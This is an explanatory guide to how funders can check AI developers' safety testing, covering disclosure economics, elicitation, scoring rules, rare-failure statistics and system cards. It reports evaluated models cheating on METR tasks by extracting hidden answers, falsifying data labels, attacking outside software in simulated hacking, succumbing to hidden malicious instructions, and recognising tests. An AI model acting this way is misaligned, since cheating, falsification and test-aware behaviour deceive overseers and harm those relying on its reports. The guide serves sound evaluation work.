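# How investors and cloud partners can verify an AI developer's safety testing

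## Who funds AI developers and what funders cannot see

Investors, cloud companies, lenders and shareholders who try to verify an artificial intelligence (AI) company's safety testing must judge from outside whether it has tested its models as well as it claims. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose models, run much of this testing themselves and decide which results to publish. Nobody else has the complete systems they test. Their funders provide capital, or computing on credit or in exchange for a stake in the company, and usually cannot repeat or inspect the tests. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot observe.

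Safety testing checks whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves as intended and has safeguards that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the common methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find ways around its safeguards. Field tests monitor a system in real use. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which test results call for which safeguards. Such a policy might require tighter security and live monitoring if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer reports its tests in a system card, a document published with the model.

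### The kinds of funder

Venture investors buy shares in young companies, and late-stage investors buy in at higher prices once the companies have revenue. In late 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* listed Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, SoftBank and Fidelity among OpenAI's investors, and Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Iconiq among Anthropic's. Some of the money in such funds belongs to pension funds, which usually have a contract with the fund manager but not with the developer.

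Cloud partners supply computing and usually resell the developer's models to their own customers. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic while providing the infrastructure it uses to train and run its models, as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. According to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, the two were both Anthropic's largest equity investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Chip suppliers have also become shareholders. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in a $26 billion private share purchase, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

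Some lenders hold convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A company that leases equipment to a developer is in much the same position as a lender, because it hands over something valuable and waits years for payment. *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* (International Business Times) reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Public shareholders are the newest funders. They paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in what *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history.

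The table gives the usual position under common forms of contract. Individual deals differ, and the parties keep many of the terms private.

| Funder | What it supplies | What it normally sees of safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and late-stage investors | Cash for shares before a listing | Published system cards and safety framework; answers to its questions before the deal; board papers if it has a board seat |
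| Pension funds behind them | Cash to the investment fund | The fund manager's summary, which may not mention safety testing |
| Cloud partners | Computing, often cash as well | Published documents; the behaviour of models that it hosts and can test for itself |
| Chip suppliers | Chips, sometimes cash for shares | Published documents; engineering data about the hardware, which reveal little about a model's behaviour |
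| Lenders | Loans, convertible notes, leased equipment | Published documents; the financial statements that the loan contract requires |
| Public shareholders | Cash for listed shares | Published documents; the prospectus and later securities filings |

None of these funders normally receives the developer's internal test records, and a large stake does not necessarily give a funder the power to demand them. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. However, strategic partners hold largely non-voting shares, as International Business Times reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so they have to get their information by contract.

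### What only the developer knows

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations. Much of this remains undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Four kinds of fact matter most to a funder reading a published result.

Funders cannot see a developer's failed test runs. A developer may run a test five times, see the model misbehave once, change something and report the sixth run. Runs can also fail for technical reasons. If the software around a model crashes during a test of hacking ability, the model scores low and looks harmless. A funder who sees only the final score cannot tell how many times the developer ran the test or why it discarded the other runs.

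Tests that a developer never ran leave even less evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluation throughout a model's life, argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, because they have a commercial interest in launching, and that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. This argument is based on incentives and does not establish how often a particular developer skips a test. A funder would struggle to find that out from outside the company.

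Developers adjust a model many times before and after release, and a test result applies only to the version tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so the published tests may not cover a company's strongest model. Internal disagreement is equally hard for funders to see. A developer may conclude in a system card that a model falls below a danger threshold without revealing that two of the people who ran the tests thought the evidence was too weak.

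For a fuller inventory, a funder can borrow from the law. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and identified seven sources of asymmetry between the company that controls a system and the party challenging it:

- the model itself, including its internal numerical weights and its outputs
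- the data used in training and testing
- documentation, which reveals design decisions and what the organisation knew
- logs of how the system behaves after release
- expertise
- compute, the processing power that serious testing needs
- infrastructure, meaning the software tools that make testing practical

Cen and colleagues wrote about litigants, but their list also suits funders well, and it shows that different funders lack different things. A cloud partner has plenty of expertise, compute and infrastructure but may still lack the documentation. A pension fund typically lacks all seven items on the list. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so good documentation and enough compute to run systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model. A funder that cannot get what it first asked for may therefore be able to request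 something else that is useful.

One case that Cen and colleagues describe shows why a description of a system is a poor substitute for the system. FST was a program that estimated how likely it was that a DNA sample came from a given person. After a court ordered disclosure of its source code, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. This omission was not in the program's documentation, and it overstated the likelihood of guilt. Courts refused to compel disclosure of the code for TrueAllele, a rival program, in 21 of the 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues surveyed. In one of those disputes, TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies.

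Litigants describe a Catch-22 in which a party must justify its request for evidence but needs the evidence to do so. A funder has one advantage over them, because it can decline to pay without a judge's permission. The strength of that threat depends on how many others want to buy. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in its offering after planning to sell 825 million, at $83 against an earlier range of $70 to $78. A single investor who made its order conditional on seeing internal test logs would probably have lost its allocation.

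### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Before a deal, a funder does not know how good the developer's testing is. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract developers with worse testing and put off those with better testing. After the deal, the funder cannot watch what the developer does with the money. This creates moral hazard, because the developer may take less care than it would if it were observed.

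Both terms come from insurance. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses adverse selection to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. Raising premiums did not solve the insurers' problem, because the people still willing to pay were increasingly those who expected to fall ill. Moral hazard arises when customers grow careless once they are insured.

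Hidden quality and hidden conduct need different remedies. Careful reading and questioning before signing helps against hidden quality, but not against a developer that tested thoroughly in the spring, took the money in the summer and halved its testing period in the autumn because a competitor was about to launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. A funder needs promises that bind the developer over time to guard against hidden conduct, and some way of learning whether the developer keeps them.

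### What ignorance does to careful developers

Akerlof's model shows who pays for hidden quality. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that half of all developers test soundly and that a stake in one of them is worth 100. The other half do not, and the same stake in one of them is worth 60. Each developer knows which kind it is. The funder knows only the proportions, so the most it will pay for any stake is the average:

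½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80

The sound developer and the unsound one each sell a stake for 80, though the sound developer's stake is worth 100 and the unsound one's is worth 60. In effect, the sound developer subsidises the unsound one by 20 per stake.

If sound developers would rather stay private or grow more slowly than sell below 90, they leave the market when the funder offers 80. The funder realises that any developer willing to sell at 80 must be unsound, and cuts its offer to 60. Sound developers stay only if unsound ones make up no more than a quarter of the market, because at a quarter the average value is exactly 90. Autor (2004) gives a similar example with used cars in his lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. Good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and lemons $1,000, and owners of good cars will not sell for less than $1,600. The good cars remain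 on sale when lemons make up 40 per cent of the total. At 50 per cent, buyers offer only $1,500 and the good cars are withdrawn.

When there are many grades of quality, the market can collapse completely. Akerlof assumed that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and that buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

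Unlike the used-car dealers in this story, AI developers can hardly afford to leave the market. Anthropic alone had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, by The Tech Portal's figures, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. A sound developer with bills of that size will accept the 80. The more likely damage is to the testing itself. As Akerlof explains, when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. If one unsound developer in a market of fifty sound and fifty unsound ones starts testing properly, the average rises from 80 to 80.4. That developer bears the whole cost of its better tests but gains only 0.4, the same as every other developer.

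Real funders can see somewhat more than this. There are few leading developers, funders know them by name, and reputations build up over repeated deals. Safety testing is also only one part of what a stake is worth, so the gap between 100 and 60 is probably too wide. The effect is therefore smaller, but it remains wherever funders cannot tell good testing from bad.

### Why silence should count against a developer, and often does not

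Sound developers can try to prove that they are sound. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how disclosure by some can lead others to disclose too. Suppose, again as an illustration, that five developers have stakes worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, and that each can prove its value at no cost. If all stay silent, a funder pays the average, 80. The developers worth 100 and 90 therefore gain by disclosing their value. The remaining three average 70, so the developer worth 80 discloses as well. The last two average 65, so the one worth 70 also discloses. Only the worst stays silent, and the funder can infer its value from that. Economists call this unravelling. On this reasoning, a funder should assume the worst about any test result that a developer declines to show.

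The conclusion depends on conditions that safety testing often fails to meet. One is that disclosure must be cheap. If proof costs 8 in the same example, the developer worth 70 would net 62 by disclosing and 65 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet, and the funder can no longer distinguish it from the one worth 60. Apart from the expense, detailed test results can expose trade secrets and help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers, predicts that some companies will publish less about their systems to avoid helping attackers.

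The funder must also know that the developer has the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can disclose only what they know. Suppose four developers are silent about a test. Three never ran it and are worth 80 on average, and the fourth ran it, got a bad result and is worth 60. A funder who cannot tell them apart values each at 75, so the fourth gains 15 by staying silent. This also gives developers a reason not to run the test, since a company that never ran it has no bad result to hide. Asking whether a developer ran a given test is therefore useful even when the developer will not reveal the result.

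Finally, the funder must be able to check what the developer says. In Autor's example of an art market, owners of good paintings cannot get a fair price by describing them as good, because owners of bad paintings say the same. He treats unravelling, in which credible disclosure separates good sellers from bad ones, as a rough inverse of the market for lemons, in which bad sellers lower the price good sellers can get because credible disclosure is missing. A system card that nobody outside the company can test is closer to the market for lemons. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the information available outside companies as often misleading. The legal liability attached to a prospectus can make a developer's claims more credible, as can founders keeping shares they could sell, or outside evaluators working inside the company, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes.

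### Where a funder's interest in safety stops

Even a funder that could see everything would want less safety than the public does. Shareholders have limited liability, so if the company causes a disaster and goes bankrupt, they lose only what they put in. Lenders lose at most what it owes them, and other people bear the rest of the damage.

Suppose a funder has invested 10 units of money in a developer. A serious accident would wipe out that investment and cause 1,000 units of harm to outsiders, whom the bankrupt company could not compensate. More testing would cut the chance of the accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and would cost the funder 0.5 units in lower returns. The funder's expected loss would fall by only 0.1 units, so it has no financial reason to pay for the testing. Outsiders' expected loss would fall by 10 units, twenty times the cost of the testing. Insurance would narrow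 the gap if the developer could buy enough, since the insurer would charge for the risk. International Business Times reported that Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure.

The usual way of valuing an investment leaves out harm to third parties unless somebody deliberately adds it, or a fine or lawsuit turns it into a cost for the company. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment as *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), where *E*(*X*) is the investor's expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely that return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes such variation. They argue that investors' checks can still encourage safer development, but they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

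Some funders have more at risk than the formula implies. A lender earns the same interest however well the developer does, so it gains nothing when a gamble pays off and may be more cautious than a shareholder. A cloud partner that resells a model could lose its own customers after an accident, as well as its stake. Pension funds own stakes in thousands of companies, so an accident large enough to damage the wider economy would hurt them through all of those holdings. They may therefore have the broadest financial interest in sound testing, although they usually have the least access to it.

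## What a safety test result can and cannot show

A developer may tell its funders that a model "was tested and is safe to release". That is too vague to be a safety claim, which is a statement about a developer's tests, or what they show, that is specific enough to be true or false. A reader can make the developer's statement checkable by splitting it into five narrower ones, all of which must be true. Different parties have the evidence for them. Some outside evaluators organise whole assessments around claims split up this way.

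| Statement | Evidence that would confirm or refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test on the version it released | Identifiers of the tested and released versions; a record of changes made in between | The developer; a cloud partner may know the identifier of the version it hosts |
| The testers did the work competently | Test logs, discarded runs, time and computing spent; a repeat of the test by somebody else | The developer and any outside evaluator; a cloud partner can repeat some tests |
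| The developer reports the result truthfully | Raw results and scoring rules, set against the published figure | The developer; outside evaluators for their own tests |
| The result supports the conclusion | Number of runs, likeness to real use, thresholds fixed in advance, behaviour after release | Partly public; the developer and cloud partners hold usage records |
| The developer acted on the result | A dated release decision; safeguards in operation | The developer holds the minutes; customers can see some of the safeguards at work |

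If a funder is 90 per cent confident in each of the five statements, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 59 per cent confident that all five are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### Which version, in which setting

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated the final checkpoint, or saved version, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The card describes that version as representative of Astra, but an outsider cannot confirm this without a record of what changed afterwards.

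Test results also depend on the instructions and safeguards around a model. OpenAI put its models through simulated office work and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. One model, Sol, produced them in 18.8 per cent of cases. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent. The rate for another model, Astra, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. A funder who sees the 8.0 per cent figure for Sol should therefore ask whether business customers can switch the policy off.

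### Drawing out what a model can do

A test can miss an ability that a model has. The testers may give the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may refuse to answer. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's abilities. Weak elicitation, or "under-elicitation", makes a model look less capable than it is. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score on those tests suggests that the model is safe.

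Under-elicitation could have reversed the finding of one of OpenAI's biology tests. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to produce a biological threat, and the expert baseline is 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, apparently well below the experts. But it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part, as OpenAI trains its models to do on such topics. Counting all of those as correct raises the score to 90 per cent, a difference of about 16 questions.

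The 90 per cent is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the 16 questions it refused wrong. Leaving those questions out gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still above the baseline. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves refusals out in this way. A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, as OpenAI did for its most advanced biology tests. The score a model would get if it did not refuse is the relevant one for judging danger, because refusals protect the public only until somebody finds a way around them.

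Drawing out a model's full abilities takes time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), while a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 business days are often necessary. OpenAI describes its ability tests as a lower bound, since longer runs, further training or different supporting software could reveal more ability. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not.

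High scores can also mislead in ways that the scores alone don't reveal. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known flaws in web-browser software, but OpenAI believes that the model's earlier exposure to such flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. In a protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model inferred from the name of a software variable that only one of the five candidates was correct. OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts and is retiring the test.

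### How a scoring rule moves the headline

METR's report on Sol shows how much a result can change when the same runs are scored differently. METR gives a model software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

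Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
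|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has some merit. METR normally records a failure when a model steals an answer, because the model has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have completed the task without cheating, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them assumes neither success nor failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the middle interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

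METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, relying instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. A funder who saw only "11.3 hours" would have placed Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and would not have known how much that figure depended on the scoring rule.

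Developers sometimes correct their published figures. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test in September after finding it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on a web-research test from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Such small corrections are a mildly good sign because they mean somebody is still checking, but they cover only the errors that the company found and decided to publish.

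### The arithmetic of rare failures

When a developer reports that a model never misbehaved in a test, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a spotless record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

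(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 test runs with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 runs cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million runs with no failures.

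Apollo's work on Astra shows how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84).

OpenAI ran a larger test by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and gave no run a 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of 4s could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks.

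### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Test runs are often less independent than they look. Suppose 300 runs consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. The test then contains about 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1 to about 10 per cent. Failures in real use are not independent either, since a person who finds a way around the safeguards can use it repeatedly and share it. Testers can allow for persistence by giving an attacker several tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attack, estimated that in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, hidden malicious instructions would succeed against Astra at least once in 15 attempts.

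The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If OpenAI's monitor caught only half of the worst cases, the bound would double to about 110 per million.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test resembles real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Changing the wording of the instructions thus reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 30.

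OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would go beyond its authorised target when facing a very difficult task. Astra's rate was 0 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. OpenAI cited this result in the launch announcement as a reason to delegate work to Astra with more confidence, but cautioned in the system card that a zero rate on this kind of test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. AISI's results support this caution, although its exercises were also simulations.

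OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks comes closer to real use than most tests. OpenAI showed another model pairs of records, one genuine and one simulated, and asked it to pick the genuine one. The model chose wrongly 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as a guide to risk inside the company.

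### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic has warned its investors about it. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails as often as it would in real use. An observed failure rate of 0.1 per cent would then mean a real rate of 0.2 per cent if the model recognises half of the tests, and 10 per cent if it recognises 99 in 100.

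Anyone reading a safety test result needs to know how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure this is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. A single run does not show that training generally has this effect. For Sol and Astra, OpenAI tracked a broader category, reasoning about grading or monitoring, and found only a slight rise during training, which varied with the data.

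Finished models now show much higher rates in some tests. Apollo found stated awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, the rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original staff conversations.

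These counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A fall in the counts therefore does not show that models recognise tests less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from AISI's tests of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5 per cent.

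A model's internal signals give only limited evidence of whether it knows it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. A simple classifier using each model's internal signals could tell test prompts from real ones more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The classifier's accuracy shows that the model's internal signals differ between the two kinds of prompt, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the model has concluded it is in a test.

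Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. The symbol let them check whether other methods could detect that recognition. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal signals, and none could reliably tell which answers would contain the symbol. For now, a funder should not accept an assurance that a developer has ruled out unspoken awareness of being tested.

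It is less certain how much models' behaviour changes when they are aware of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite a study of open models that found at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic reports only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same but varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, though models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee.

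When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check cannot rule out that a model recognised a test without saying so. Apollo took a stricter view of its own results. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the rates of test awareness and the short testing period. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

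The limitation was easy to miss at launch. The alignment paragraph in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol, but did not mention evaluation awareness. The matching paragraph of the revised system card includes the same comparison and refers readers to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes a good result harder to interpret. Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect and report bad behaviour. If a future model showed far less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

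### From the result to the decision

Outsiders can partly see whether a developer acted on its tests. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI uses for its "High" danger level, so OpenAI applies the safeguards for that level. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability, and it paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Customers can see some of the resulting refusals, but not the internal safeguards report behind the decision or whether OpenAI's safety advisers wanted stricter measures.

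Thresholds need the same scrutiny as scores. OpenAI calls its biology thresholds indicative, and several of the newest are preliminary ones it set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That is reasonable for a new test. But a pass means very little if the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score, so a funder should ask when the developer set it.

### Questions to put to any reported result

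A reader without technical training can ask:

- Which version of the model did the testers use, with which instructions and safeguards, and what changed before release?
- How long did the testers have, what did they do to draw out the model's abilities, and how did they count refusals?
- What counted as a success, a failure or cheating, and what would the figure be under a different rule?
- How many runs did the testers discard, and why?
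- How many runs were there, and how many different situations did they cover? If there were no failures, divide 3 by the number of situations for a cautious bound.
- How does the test differ from ordinary use, and from use by somebody determined to cause harm?
- How often did the model recognise that it was in a test, and how did the testers find out?
- Which result would have delayed the release, and did the developer write that down before testing began?

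## Reading a developer's published safety reports

Most funders have to start with what a developer has published. The safety framework comes first, because it sets out what the developer promised. The system card describes what the developer then did. Some developers also publish a risk report, in which they use the tests and safeguards to judge how dangerous a model is overall. The previous model's system card is worth reading last, since comparing the two cards shows which tests and promises the developer has dropped or reworded.

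System cards can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what developers disclose after release. A reader who opens such a card unprepared can only follow the developer's choice of topics. It is better to first copy the exact wording of each danger threshold from the framework, along with its safeguards and the framework's version number, and then search the card for each threshold. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) condenses the cards into summary tables, which are useful for finding the right card but too brief to replace it.

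### Following one threshold through the documents

Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how the developer's framework words it. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors". In version 3.3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed this to models that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. A model that helped a well-funded group fix failed laboratory work in days instead of months, but could not replace a leading virologist, might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

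*Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's critical review of that model's system card, calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach. He points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in the framework but a clarification in the card. A funder who read only the card could easily have concluded that the threshold had not changed. The new wording may be reasonable if a shortage of top experts is the main obstacle to making such weapons, but readers have only Anthropic's word for that, which Mowshowitz does not accept.

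The next step is to find the tests and the conclusion. In its card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, Anthropic reports evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, which is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the damage could be severe. Anthropic concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison does not show how close either model is to the weapons threshold, so the reader must look in the stronger model's card for direct evidence. The reader must also trust that Anthropic's tests could detect a dangerous difference between the two models, and that it assessed the stronger one properly.

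Eight weeks later, Anthropic again relied on a comparison, writing in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The word "overall" matters because a model can be weaker on average and still be stronger at the one task that a threshold concerns.

Small increases can also add up across comparisons of this kind. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the last and treats any that is up to 5 per cent stronger as "not more capable". After five releases, the newest model could be about 28 per cent stronger than the one the developer originally assessed (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A funder should therefore trace the comparisons back to a model that the developer tested directly against the threshold.

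A finding that a model has crossed a threshold needs less checking than a finding that it has not. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "High" category for biology, it took on the burden of extra safeguards, so it had little reason to exaggerate. A developer that finds its model below the threshold avoids that burden. A funder with limited time should focus on the negative findings, especially those where the framework's wording has recently changed.

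### Comparing a card with the one before

In the Opus 4.8 card in May, Anthropic compared the new model with its "most capable model", but in the Opus 5 card in July, it used its "most capable general-access model" for the comparison. A reader could easily miss the added phrase, which refers to a narrower group of models.

Anthropic releases its strongest class of model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a funder needs to know which form Anthropic tested for each score on a dangerous ability.

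Edits to a published card can change its promises as well as its figures. In February 2026, Anthropic changed a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card from covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to covering "all future frontier models" above that level. Anthropic said the new wording matched the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, which a reader can confirm by opening that card. This check matters because the added word could exempt some models. On the same day, Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 and added links to it. The card had been public for at least four days, so a funder who had finished reading it before then would have missed the report.

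Saving a dated copy of each document lets readers compare the tests in the old card with those in the new one. If a test has disappeared, the developer may have had a good reason, such as models scoring so highly that the test no longer distinguished between them. The developer should give that reason in the new card, and should also explain any decision to replace a number with a phrase such as "no significant concerns".

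### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table draws on summaries in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

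| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; major changes reported within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All covered developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | The public | Before release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
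| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Funders see only the first two. A system card can serve as the transparency report, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a funder who reads that Anthropic complies with "its framework" should check which of the two Anthropic means.

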